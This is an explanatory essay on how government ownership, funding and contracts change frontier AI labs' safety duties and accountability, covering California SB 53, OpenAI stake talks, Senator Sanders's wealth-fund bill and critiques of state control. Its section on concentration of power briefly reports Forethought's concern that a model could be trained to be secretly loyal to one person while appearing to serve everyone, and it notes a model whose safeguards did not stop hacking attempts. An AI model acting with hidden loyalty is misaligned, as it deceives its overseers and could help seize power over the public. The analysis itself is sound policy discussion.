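# How state ownership or sponsorship of frontier AI labs changes their safety obligations

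## How states own, fund and hire frontier AI labs

A frontier AI lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Most are companies that grew on private money, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. Governments buy models from these labs, subsidise some of the labs and hold shares in a few. Some governments have also founded AI companies. Any such ownership, funding or contract counts as a state tie.

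State ties matter for safety because the government that writes and enforces the rules for labs may also own a lab, pay for its computers or rely on its models in military operations. How much this changes a lab's safety duties depends on the kind of tie and the source of each duty.

Lawmakers need a more precise definition of the frontier than "at or near the highest level". California adopted one in September 2025 in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). AGORA's archive copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead defines frontier systems by performance, as those no more than a year behind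 the best. A lab that got close to the best models without exceeding California's threshold would meet the performance test but fall outside the act. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training runs grow, and California's Department of Technology must reassess the definitions every year from 2027.

### Where safety obligations come from

A safety obligation is a duty to prevent, test for, report or answer for serious harm from a model. It can come from statute, contract, liability law or a lab's own public promises. Several of these can require the same act, such as testing before release whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. Who may complain if the lab skips the test depends on the source of the duty.

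A statutory duty is owed to the public, and a public authority enforces it. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, counting affiliates. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how they assess dangerous capabilities and what they do when a model has them. Every frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. A person harmed by a model cannot sue for that penalty, but safety staff who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger can sue in their own names.

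New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the act has two tiers of duty, and large developers must follow the frameworks they publish. The state's Department of Financial Services has broad powers to make and enforce rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

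Under a contract, the lab owes its duty to the other party. A defence ministry that buys a model can ask for extra tests, secure hosting or a right to inspect. It can also ask the lab to drop limits that apply to every other customer. If the lab breaks a term, the ministry can sue or end the contract. Outsiders can usually do neither, and often cannot read the terms. Contracts can also override statutes. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body, so a federal customer may be able to negotiate terms that remove a duty the lab owes to Californians.

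Liability law, mainly negligence and product liability, mostly applies after harm has occurred. A lab must take reasonable care towards people whom its conduct could foreseeably injure, and those people can enforce the duty by suing for damages, without needing a regulator to agree that the case is worth bringing. SB 53 doesn't affect such claims, because its duties add to those under other law and don't limit existing remedies. A lab's ties to a state may matter a great deal to a victim, because under sovereign immunity nobody can sue or regulate a state without its consent, subject to exceptions.

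Public promises include safety frameworks, usage policies and the pledges labs make at international summits, none of which are made to anyone in particular. If a lab breaks one, customers can leave, staff can resign and journalists can write about it, but the lab can also just change the text. In California, a large developer that departs from its own published framework now breaks the law. The lab still writes the framework, though, and may change it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Attorney General can therefore enforce a lab's current framework but has much less say over later versions.

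### What each tie gives the state

A tie to a lab may give a government information (test results, incident reports, early access to models), a veto over some decisions, board seats, control of use, or control of release. Control of use means deciding what the government's own staff may do with a model it has bought. Control of release is wider and covers whether a model is released, when, and to whom.

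Few leading AI labs now have no government work. In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that Anthropic placed engineers inside the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, to help with cyber operations against China. The essay reports no known evidence that Chinese labs are as deeply involved in military work, though such work could go unreported in a system as closed as China's.

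The Chinese state does hold shares in DeepSeek, however. DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026 at more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), The Information reported. According to TrendForce's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* (2026), investors had to put their money into a partnership managed by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, and leave it there for five years, so that Liang would keep absolute control of the company. The only exception was the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund. The whole round came to roughly 15 percent of DeepSeek's valuation, and the fund supplied only part of it, so the state is a minority shareholder, though on better terms than the other investors.

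Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, instead set up a company, Humain, in May 2025 and has paid for most of its growth, Fortune (2026) reported in September. Under a preliminary deal, the oil company Aramco would take a minority stake and the fund would keep majority ownership and strategic control, according to Arab News' *Aramco agrees to take minority stake in PIF-backed AI firm Humain* (2025). Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, wants to list its shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. A New York listing would make a Saudi state company answerable to American securities regulators for what it tells investors.

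The table gives one current example of each kind of tie between a state and a lab. Humain, Sarvam AI and Argonne train models that are well behind the best American and Chinese ones, and the table includes them only because they are clear examples.

| Tie | Example | What the tie gives the state |
|---|---|---|
| Private lab without government work | Safe Superintelligence (US), a venture-funded start-up with no announced government contract | Nothing beyond the powers it has over any company |
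| Private lab with defence contracts | OpenAI (US) | Control of use, as far as the contract goes; information and early access if the terms provide for them |
| Lab with a minority state shareholder | DeepSeek (China) | Usually votes in proportion to the shares; a veto, a board seat or extra information only by special agreement |
| Lab dependent on public grants or computing power | Sarvam AI (India), which trains on processors that the government's IndiaAI Mission subsidises | Information through grant conditions, and the leverage of being able to stop the supply |
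| State-owned company | Humain (Saudi Arabia) | The power to choose the board, and through the board a veto and control of release |
| Government laboratory run by a contractor | Argonne National Laboratory (US), which the Department of Energy owns and a University of Chicago company runs | Control of the research programme, budget and release through the operating contract; the contractor employs the staff |

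The size of a state's shareholding is a poor guide to the power that comes with it. When the US government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, Intel announced that the government would have no board seat and no special governance or information rights. In 2021, a Chinese state entity bought only 1 percent of a key Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and a large AI developer, and got one of the subsidiary's three board seats. OpenAI and the US government have discussed a 5 percent stake, according to Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). If that deal goes ahead, the government's power over OpenAI will depend more on the shareholder agreement than on the percentage.

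### Soft nationalization

Nationalization usually means that a state takes ownership of private assets. In soft nationalization, a government gradually gains control of labs as its security concerns grow, and it may never own them. It can demand reports on training runs, vet customers, decide who may see a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), limit what a lab does with its computing power, put its own people into management, or buy shares. These measures range from ordinary regulation to something close to command. A government can combine them as needed, and the distinction between regulating a lab and running it eventually becomes unclear.

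The reasons to expect this path in the United States are mostly practical. Several owners of frontier labs are worth more than a trillion dollars each, and their AI teams are closely integrated with the rest of the business. Buying them out would be extremely expensive and lead to years of litigation. A government that cares mainly about cyber operations, weapons and denying technology to rivals can get what it wants without a buyout. This argument assumes a fairly normal political climate. A government badly frightened by AI that outperforms humans at everything might decide that a buyout was worth the cost and litigation.

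The Cairo Review essay sets out the American version in stages. The first is visibility, through reports, evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. The second is conditional permission, in which the government has a say over risky deployments and who gets access. The third is operational integration, with classified development and priority access to hardware. Outright seizure becomes a serious option only if all this fails or a crisis intervenes. By this measure, Washington's formal position in June 2026 was still at an early stage. An executive order that month rejected licensing and set up a voluntary way for labs to give the government access to models for 30 days before release, but on paper the government had no power to block the release.

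The same month, the government stopped a release anyway. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic under export-control law, requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere could access the company's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department had published no criteria for such a decision. The legal basis was also new, because foreigners' remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export. International access to Fable resumed on 1 July with tighter guardrails. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the interval working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

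The legal relationship between a state and a company shows who owns or pays whom, but not necessarily who has control. The US government owned no shares in Anthropic when it decided, for more than two weeks, who in the world could use the company's best models. Its stake in Intel, by contrast, came without even a board seat.

In China, a lab's formal ownership is an even weaker guide to who controls it. The state can register and review models, allocate computing power, direct the purchases of state-owned companies and give firms administrative guidance without owning them. The Cairo Review essay calls this "state steering" and argues that seizing a lab could drive away the engineers who make it valuable. DeepSeek's founder may have absolute control under company law and still have to follow government instructions. Two governments have power over Humain, because the Saudi government owns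 the company and the US government licenses the export of the American chips it needs.

The most direct form of state involvement is a government building frontier AI itself. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call this a US National Project and compare it with the light-touch regulation of private labs that prevailed when they wrote. They rate the risk of misuse as low under a national project and high under light-touch regulation, because a central authority can impose safeguards and keep models from spreading. They rate the risk that people lose control of the AI as high under both, and they think a national project makes war more likely. These ratings are judgements by two researchers who favour an international halt, not measurements. Their reasoning is still useful, because ownership lets a state decide who gets a model but does not by itself make the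 model behave as intended.

### Accountability and external audit

Accountability and external audits are different, and a lab can be subject to one without the other. A lab is accountable when someone can demand an answer from it and impose a consequence if the answer is bad. In an external audit, people whom neither the lab nor its owner controls examine the lab's models or practices and can report what they find.

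California's Attorney General, for example, can seek a fine from a lab that breaks its safety framework, but SB 53 does not provide for on-site inspections. A large developer has to describe its approach to using outside assessors and how far they were involved with each new model, but it does not have to give them access to anything in particular. The Attorney General may well depend on the lab's own documents, or on an employee who speaks up, to learn of a breach.

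The reverse was true of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose testers were free to publish their findings but had no power to make the Chinese company fix anything. In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models, published a joint assessment of the model's hacking abilities. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, Kimi K3 broke all the way through a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

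Brundage and colleagues would not count testing of that sort as a full audit. They reserve the term for rigorous checks of a company's safety claims, with deep access to non-public material such as training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. They grade audits on four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, while at the highest an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, which nobody yet knows how to do. They also want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence, which becomes a problem when a state owns the lab. Government inspectors are outsiders at a private company, but if the same government owned the company, they would be working for its owner and their visit would no longer be an external audit, however competent they were. CAISI's testing of labs that sell to the Pentagon is an intermediate case,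 because the examiner belongs to the same government as the customer.

There are three main views on how state ties affect the accountability and auditing of frontier AI labs. The first is that ties make labs more accountable, because ministers answer to voters and a government that owns a lab can order it to stop without first proving that it broke a rule. The second is that ties weaken outside checks, because a state that profits from a lab or uses its models in war has reasons to excuse it, and can use secrecy and legal immunity to block outside scrutiny. The third is that ownership matters much less than whether the lab's owner, customer and regulator are separate bodies, though it is disputed whether one part of a state can effectively police another.

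## The case that public ownership makes labs more accountable

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and the security technologist Bruce Schneier both want the American public to own frontier labs, though they disagree about how. Both object that a few executives and investors make decisions that affect everyone. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a New York Times essay of early June 2026, Senator Sanders wrote that the future of AI "must not be decided behind closed doors in Silicon Valley". Schneier and the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders propose turning OpenAI and Anthropic into government agencies if investors give up on them, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026).

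The argument begins with the people a lab's managers have to satisfy. OpenAI and Anthropic each started out as a safer alternative to companies such as Google and Meta, but Schneier and Sanders think market incentives turned them into the kind of company their founders had feared. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance a stated mission against profit. But Delaware law, which governs both, lets only sizeable shareholders sue over that balance, so members of the public can't sue if they think a lab has put revenue ahead of safety.

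Investors also have reason to want early releases. A frontier model costs a great deal to train and loses much of its commercial value within months, when a better one appears. If a model would otherwise lead the market for six months, a one-month delay for extra safety tests would shorten that period by about a sixth. The lab's investors would bear the lost revenue, while most of the benefit of the tests would go to people who own no shares.

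A public owner could accept the loss because it has no outside investors to repay and is supposed to care about harm to the whole population. Schneier and Sanders would have the government limit training by weighing its cost against its public benefit. They also expect savings from ending the rival training runs that labs use to impress investors. This approach works best if the public lab has no serious competitors. If other labs keep releasing models, a government might feel as much pressure to keep up as any investor.

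The last step in the argument is that a public lab's managers would answer to elected officials. Congress could set the budget, call managers to testify and write safety conditions into law. As an agency, the lab would also be subject to inspectors general and freedom-of-information law. This step is the most open to doubt, because congressional elections come every two years and depend on many issues besides AI, and a lab could release and retire several models between elections. In practice, the managers would answer to committees and officials whose attention and expertise vary a lot.

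### A national laboratory and a utility

Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. A public body would develop new models, much as the national laboratories do research, under stricter oversight from Congress than venture capitalists ever imposed. The data centres that run the models would operate like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and strict rules on prices. Schneier and Sanders don't mention it in the essay, but the split could benefit safety, because the people deciding whether a model is ready would no longer depend on the income from running it.

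A government that waits for labs to fail before buying them could pay far less than it would for thriving ones, which answers the usual objection about cost. But the plan would do nothing about profitable labs, which have the most money to spend on larger models.

Pay is a harder problem. Schneier and Sanders would bring salaries into line with the civil service and let anyone unhappy with that leave. If private rivals survived, many researchers would probably join them, including safety specialists, and the public lab could fall behind the frontier. The comparison with national laboratories is also less exact than it sounds, because contractors run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 laboratories, including Argonne, so Congress controls their managers only indirectly.

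Researchers at Switzerland's public universities built a language model called Apertus on public supercomputers. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, rate it far above OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for transparency and compliance with European law, but concede that it doesn't seriously compete on performance. Apertus is good evidence that a public body can build a model openly, though a state might be less open about a model with military value.

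### Half of every company

Senator Sanders has introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, that would keep the labs as companies and give the government half of each. Companies would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares. Each would have to issue as many new shares as already exist, which would halve every existing owner's percentage. The tax would apply to each class of share, so founders couldn't outvote the public by holding a special class with extra votes. Later share issues would trigger the same tax, keeping the public's stake at half.

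The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts, including data-centre operators and chip suppliers as well as frontier labs. Among model developers, it covers those whose models took at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate its AI business from them within 90 days.

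A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares and fill as many board seats as the shares allow. The commission would have to promote public safety, along with worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors it chooses could put those goals ahead of the company's profits, and the bill shields them from lawsuits for doing so. For safety, this provision may matter more than the size of the stake, because a director who had to protect the shareholders' money would find it hard to vote against a profitable release.

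Another clause could weaken that power by barring the commission from using its votes in a way that coordinates the conduct of competing companies. The clause protects competition, but it might also stop the commission from making several labs delay a dangerous kind of model together. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office quotes him in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* as saying that Americans must have "the ability to slow it down", but slowing one lab at a time would mostly send its customers to the others.

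The commission's independence is uncertain too. The president would choose its members from lists that the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House draw up. If one party held all three offices, the other would have little protection beyond a rule limiting each party to four members. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But in May 2025, the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of two other federal boards with similar protection from dismissal while their lawsuits continued.

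### The 2026 talks on a government stake

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first floated a much smaller version of public ownership, a government stake, in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. Trump publicly took up the idea on 5 June 2026, days after Senator Sanders's essay. He said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called the prospect "a beautiful thing", according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*.

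Fortune (2026) reported that when the senator published his bill on 18 June, the White House still hadn't said how large a stake it wanted or how it would use one. Two officials were talking about how to share out the money. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to use the shares to fund Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children.

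In late June OpenAI delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request. On 2 July the Financial Times first reported talks on giving the US government a 5 percent stake in OpenAI, and said that OpenAI had suggested similar stakes in other American labs. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. A person quoted in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, values the stake at $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, and adds that the plan may need an act of Congress.

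Anthropic had proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI, as Senator Sanders pointed out in his essay, but this was not an offer of its own shares. An unnamed source told Reuters that the company and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that Google and Meta had given no sign of taking part either.

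Public reporting on the talks largely stops in early July, with no terms set or agreement announced. The senator's bill had no official cosponsors when he introduced it, and Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to become law under Republican control of Congress. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless it passes first.

A government can also have a say in a company's decisions without taking a share of its profits. When Nippon Steel merged with U.S. Steel, the American company gave the White House a "golden share", which lets the government veto plant closures and certain other decisions. Officials could ask a lab for a similar veto over the release of a model, but they have not said whether they will.

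| Proposal | Share of profits | Say over safety |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported offer | 5 percent, possibly for payments to citizens | None announced; 5 percent of the votes if the shares carry ordinary voting rights |
| Senator Sanders's bill | Half | Half the votes, and directors who may put public safety above profit |
| Schneier and Sanders's plan | Any surplus, though profit is not the aim | Full control of development, under Congress |
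| A golden share like the one in U.S. Steel | None from the golden share itself | A veto over whichever decisions the agreement lists |

### When control brings constitutional duties

The US Constitution restricts the government but places few limits on private companies. A private lab can close a user's account over the user's politics without violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A lab under government control might not have that freedom. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1995 decision in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation*.

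The artist Michael Lebron wanted to use a billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station for a work attacking the politics of the Coors brewing family. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, refused because the work was political. Under the statute that created Amtrak, the company was not a government agency, but the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not exempt it from the First Amendment simply by declaring this. The Court held that Amtrak was part of the government for First Amendment purposes because Congress had created it by special law to pursue government goals and the government had kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. The case then returned to the appeals court, where Lebron lost because the court found Amtrak's refusal constitutional.

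A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would fall far short of this test. OpenAI's founders set it up under ordinary corporate law, and a shareholder with 5 percent of the votes cannot choose a board. The government might still violate the Constitution if it ordered the company to silence a user, but that would be true whether or not it owned shares.

A 50 percent stake is a closer case. Senator Sanders's bill gives the holding public purposes and aims to make it last, but most of the companies would still be formed under state law. Half the votes is also not a majority, though it might work like one. Many shareholders in a listed company never vote, so an owner that always voted half the shares would win most contested board elections. A court would have to decide whether that was equivalent to the permanent right to appoint directors in *Lebron*. *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026), a proposal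 from the campaign of Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed, is nearer to the Amtrak arrangement. It calls for public control of half the board seats plus one.

Even full ownership doesn't always settle whether the Constitution applies to a lab. It plainly would if Congress turned the lab into an agency, as Schneier and Sanders suggest, but it might not after a temporary rescue. In 1974 the Supreme Court declined to treat the freight railway Conrail as part of the government, although the president could appoint a majority of its directors, because that control was meant to end. A federal appeals court reasoned similarly in 2017 about Fannie Mae, a mortgage company that a federal agency had been running since 2008. If a contractor ran the lab, as at Argonne, the contractor might also count as private.

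Where *Lebron* does apply, it mostly limits what a lab may do. The lab could not punish users for their opinions, and its staff would have some constitutional protection if they spoke publicly about a danger. But the Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution does not generally require the government to protect people from harm by others, so *Lebron* would not oblige a state-controlled lab to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. It might also make some precautions harder, since a user banned for asking dangerous questions could challenge the ban as a restriction on speech.

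### The shareholder objection

Critics of government stakes say that a passive shareholder gains an interest in the share price but no power over safety. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a government that buys from AI companies and investigates them cannot stay neutral once it owns part of them (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Axios pointed out that if the government owned 5 percent of OpenAI, it would have money at stake whenever it considered limiting one of the company's releases.

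Sanders and Schneier favour nationalization but agree with much of this. They argue that if a public fund owned part of Nvidia, its managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They also claim that Norway's oil-funded wealth fund has not made oil companies greener and that the country's dependence on those companies has held back its climate policy. But the fund is barred from owning more than 10 percent of a listed company and usually owns much less, so it has never had the votes to redirect an oil company. Its record is therefore weak evidence of what a public owner could do with half the votes and a block of directors.

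The government's financial incentive to approve a dangerous model depends on the size of its stake. A holding worth $42.6 billion is less than 1 percent of annual federal revenue, so it provides only a weak incentive. Senator Sanders's fund would be worth about $7 trillion by his office's estimate, more than a year of federal revenue. Its payments would depend on its market value, starting at a little over $1,000 a year for each American. A commission that blocked a lucrative model could therefore shrink everyone's payment, and people would complain to politicians. Under his plan, the shares that give the public its votes would also give it a strong financial reason to approve releases.

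The senator answers that his fund would not be passive, since its directors could legally put safety first. They would then be allowed to resist the financial pressure, but the pressure would remain. Sanders and Schneier would avoid the problem by raising money through taxes and leaving control to public labs that have no share price. A golden share could separate money from control inside a private company. None of these replies solves the problem for the 5 percent offer as the press has described it. The administration had already persuaded OpenAI to delay a model without owning any of the company, so a passive stake would give officials a new reason to allow releases but no new power to stop them.

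## The case that state ties weaken outside checks

Several kinds of outsider can check a private lab, including regulators, courts, rival labs, journalists and former employees. The government is the most powerful of them, and a state tie makes it partly an insider. People who distrust state ties for this reason agree on little else. They include libertarians who want light regulation of everything and researchers who fear that a small group could use AI to take over a country.

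Critics of state ties to AI labs worry about conflicts of interest, secrecy, the loss of anyone able to refuse the state, and the concentration of power. Each of these risks varies depending on whether the state contracts with a lab, holds shares in it or owns it outright.

### Conflicts of interest

Nat Purser of the digital-rights group Public Knowledge objects to a government stake in OpenAI because it would make the government both a shareholder and a regulator, according to WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026). A 5 percent stake would create only a weak financial conflict, but a government can also depend on a company without owning any of it. *The Economics of Regulation* (1971), by the economist Alfred Kahn, argues that a commission responsible for keeping a public utility service going comes to protect the companies that provide it. President Carter later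 put Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares but owned no shares in the airlines. Kahn decided that the airlines had captured the board so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help passengers.

*The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, cites Kahn and opposes both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalization, meaning equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. R Street argues that competing firms find good technology better than officials can, that officials who gain influence over a lab will use it for political ends, and that even a partial stake gives them enough influence to do so. To support the second claim, it quotes findings by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, of politically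 motivated interference and unclear lines of responsibility in state-owned companies. To support the third, it points out that the Trump administration used its golden share in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open.

The steel case is good evidence that officials will use a veto for political ends. Keeping the plant open cost the company money, so the case does little to show that they will put profit first. At an AI lab, political motives could lead officials to hold a model back as easily as to rush it out. The veto also came from the special terms of the golden share, which the government's ordinary shares in Intel don't have. R Street's Adam Thierer says in the institute's *Statement on the Trump administration's proposed stake in OpenAI* that the 5 percent plan would give the government greater control over the sector, though a passive stake adds no formal power.

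Kahn's work also raises a problem for R Street's suggestion to use taxes or generally applicable regulation instead of ownership. If regulators protect the companies they rely on even when they own no shares, selling the state's shares won't end that protection.

The conflict of interest is mild for a small passive shareholding and grows with the stake. Under full ownership, officials also risk embarrassment, because a government that finds its own lab unsafe has to admit failure. A contract creates a conflict when the government can't easily replace the supplier. A defence ministry that has planned its operations around one model has a strong reason not to want bad news about it, even if the contract is worth little.

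### Secrecy

Classified contracts make a lab's work secret in a way that state shareholding does not. *Clawed*, an essay in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, reports that until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only language model available for the Pentagon's classified work, which includes intelligence gathering and combat operations. Ball was the primary staff drafter of the White House's AI Action Plan, according to EconTalk (2026). Outsiders could test the public version of Claude, but they could not see how it performed in the classified work.

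A state-run project could keep its models secret, along with accidents and test results. An essay in Lawfare argues that nothing would make the public more suspicious of AI than a secret, militarised project. It compares AI with nuclear power, which lost public trust in the United States partly because people associated it with weapons, although it caused only 11 deaths there in 70 years. The comparison concerns trust and doesn't show that secrecy made reactors more dangerous.

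There is a serious case for some secrecy, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the lab's safeguards. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on a year-long investigation into how a national project could protect frontier research, and on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators and intelligence professionals. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is more doubtful about merging labs into one project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can). It predicts that a merged project would be harder to steal from but would also attract earlier and more serious attacks. It argues that the US government could provide strong security for several labs or require it of them. Either way, a lab can secure its weights and still let outsiders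 publish what they find about its models, so the need for security doesn't justify hiding the lab's safety record.

### The loss of a party that can refuse

A private lab can decline to sell a model for a use it thinks unsafe. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred Claude from carrying out mass surveillance of Americans or controlling lethal autonomous weapons, which find and kill targets without a human decision. The Trump administration accepted both limits when it expanded the contract in July 2025, but later demanded terms that allowed all lawful uses.

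Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which bars it from some or all defence work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also said he would bar military contractors from any commercial relations with the company, though Ball thinks he almost certainly lacks the power to do so. Ball agrees with the Pentagon that a company probably shouldn't set policy for the military through a contract. But officials could have cancelled the contract and told other suppliers not to accept similar terms. Punishing the refusal gave every other lab a reason to agree in advance.

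The risk comes mainly from contracts and increases with the share of a lab's business that the government can threaten. A minority shareholding adds little unless it carries votes or a veto. Under full ownership, officials who want to use a model can order the lab to supply it, so the lab can no longer refuse, although individual employees can still resign.

It is doubtful that resignations would protect anyone. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, imagines the government forcing a lab to produce a version of its model that no longer refuses military requests. Senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, probably leave first, because they have strong convictions and enough money to quit, and the order affects their work most directly. The lab then loses the people best able to say what is wrong with the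 new model. In another of jhallard's scenarios, labs compete to be the government's easiest partner and adjust their safety norms to please the administration. Staff may also lose influence as labs automate research, since executives are easier to pressure than hundreds of researchers whom the lab can't replace. The scenarios are invented, as jhallard admits, but they identify a loss that a government would find hard to see.

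In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economics writer Noah Smith takes the state's side. He thinks the dispute exposed an unavoidable conflict between companies and the nation-state, which must keep its monopoly on the use of force. Ball's essay ends by warning against assuming that democratic control and government control are the same. Smith's argument would be much stronger if one company had a decisive weapon that nobody else could make, because its refusal would amount to a private veto over national defence. If several companies sell similar models, the government can buy elsewhere when one refuses.

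### Concentration of power

Forethought's researchers examined the effects of Western governments merging their AGI projects into one. Rival labs have the expertise to spot a competitor's misconduct and a commercial reason to expose it, and a merger would remove those rivals. It would also end the competition that makes labs sell their best models widely, so people outside the project would have weaker AI. The project would probably work more closely with the White House than any one of several labs could, because a president has limited time.

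The most extreme danger is a coup. In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought pointed out that anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. AI systems that could do the work of those people would remove that need. Someone at a lab might also train a model to be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve everyone. If there were only a single project, fewer independent experts could notice. But the leaders of a private lab could attempt the same thing, so keeping the state out would not fully prevent this.

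Forethought's best guess is that centralization would be "net bad", though its researchers are very uncertain. They assume the government can regulate and secure several labs reasonably well, and that a single project could ignore its internal checks once it was powerful enough. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) below 10 percent. Someone who thought it much higher could accept most of their analysis and still prefer one project, because each extra lab adds to the risk that someone builds an uncontrollable system.

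Their argument is more about the number of independent projects than who owns them. If the government took small stakes in five competing labs, there would still be five competing labs. Senator Sanders's bill falls between separate projects and a single one, because one commission would vote the public's half of every company. The bill's clause against coordinating competitors would help keep the companies independent.

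Smaller ties can also accumulate, and the Intel stake shows how one can turn into another. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, the government paid for the stake with grant money left over from the CHIPS Act, a subsidy programme for chipmakers, so it needed no new appropriation from Congress. A president who can convert grants into shares avoids Congress's control over spending, which is one of the main checks on the office.

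### Would a state project slow the race or speed it up?

Competition gives labs a reason to skimp on safety, and both sides of this dispute want less competition. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a state takeover. In *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, he compared AI with the Covid pandemic, when the US government reacted late and crudely but then spent trillions of dollars within weeks. According to *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, his prediction assumes that investment in AI will keep growing enormously, that this investment will be enough to reach AGI, and that AGI will be essential to military competition. A reader could accept all three assumptions and still expect the government to rely on contractors, as it does for fighter jets.

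Supporters of a state project say a government could stop American labs from racing one another, which no single company can do. It could also negotiate with China, and it might gain a larger lead by pooling the country's computing power. A larger lead could make development safer because the country would have time to pause and test its systems before a rival caught up.

Critics reply that China would respond with its own national project. The Lawfare essay warns of a race that the United States might not win. Forethought's researchers add that a merged project could be slower and more bureaucratic, and that China might try to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. They also expect smaller domestic benefits than supporters do, because teams inside one project can race each other and rivalry between companies sometimes improves safety, as when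 labs scrutinise each other's models or publish safety research to look responsible.

For a state project to reduce racing, the government must be willing to use its lead for safety after winning support by promising to beat China. Supporters must also assume that regulation can't restrain private labs equally well, and that China would accept an agreement that both countries could verify. Critics must assume that China would react more strongly to a government project than it already does to American companies, and that it has enough chips to speed up. They must also assume that domestic regulation would work, because otherwise private labs would keep racing. Forethought concedes that it could be wrong about both China's response and domestic regulation.

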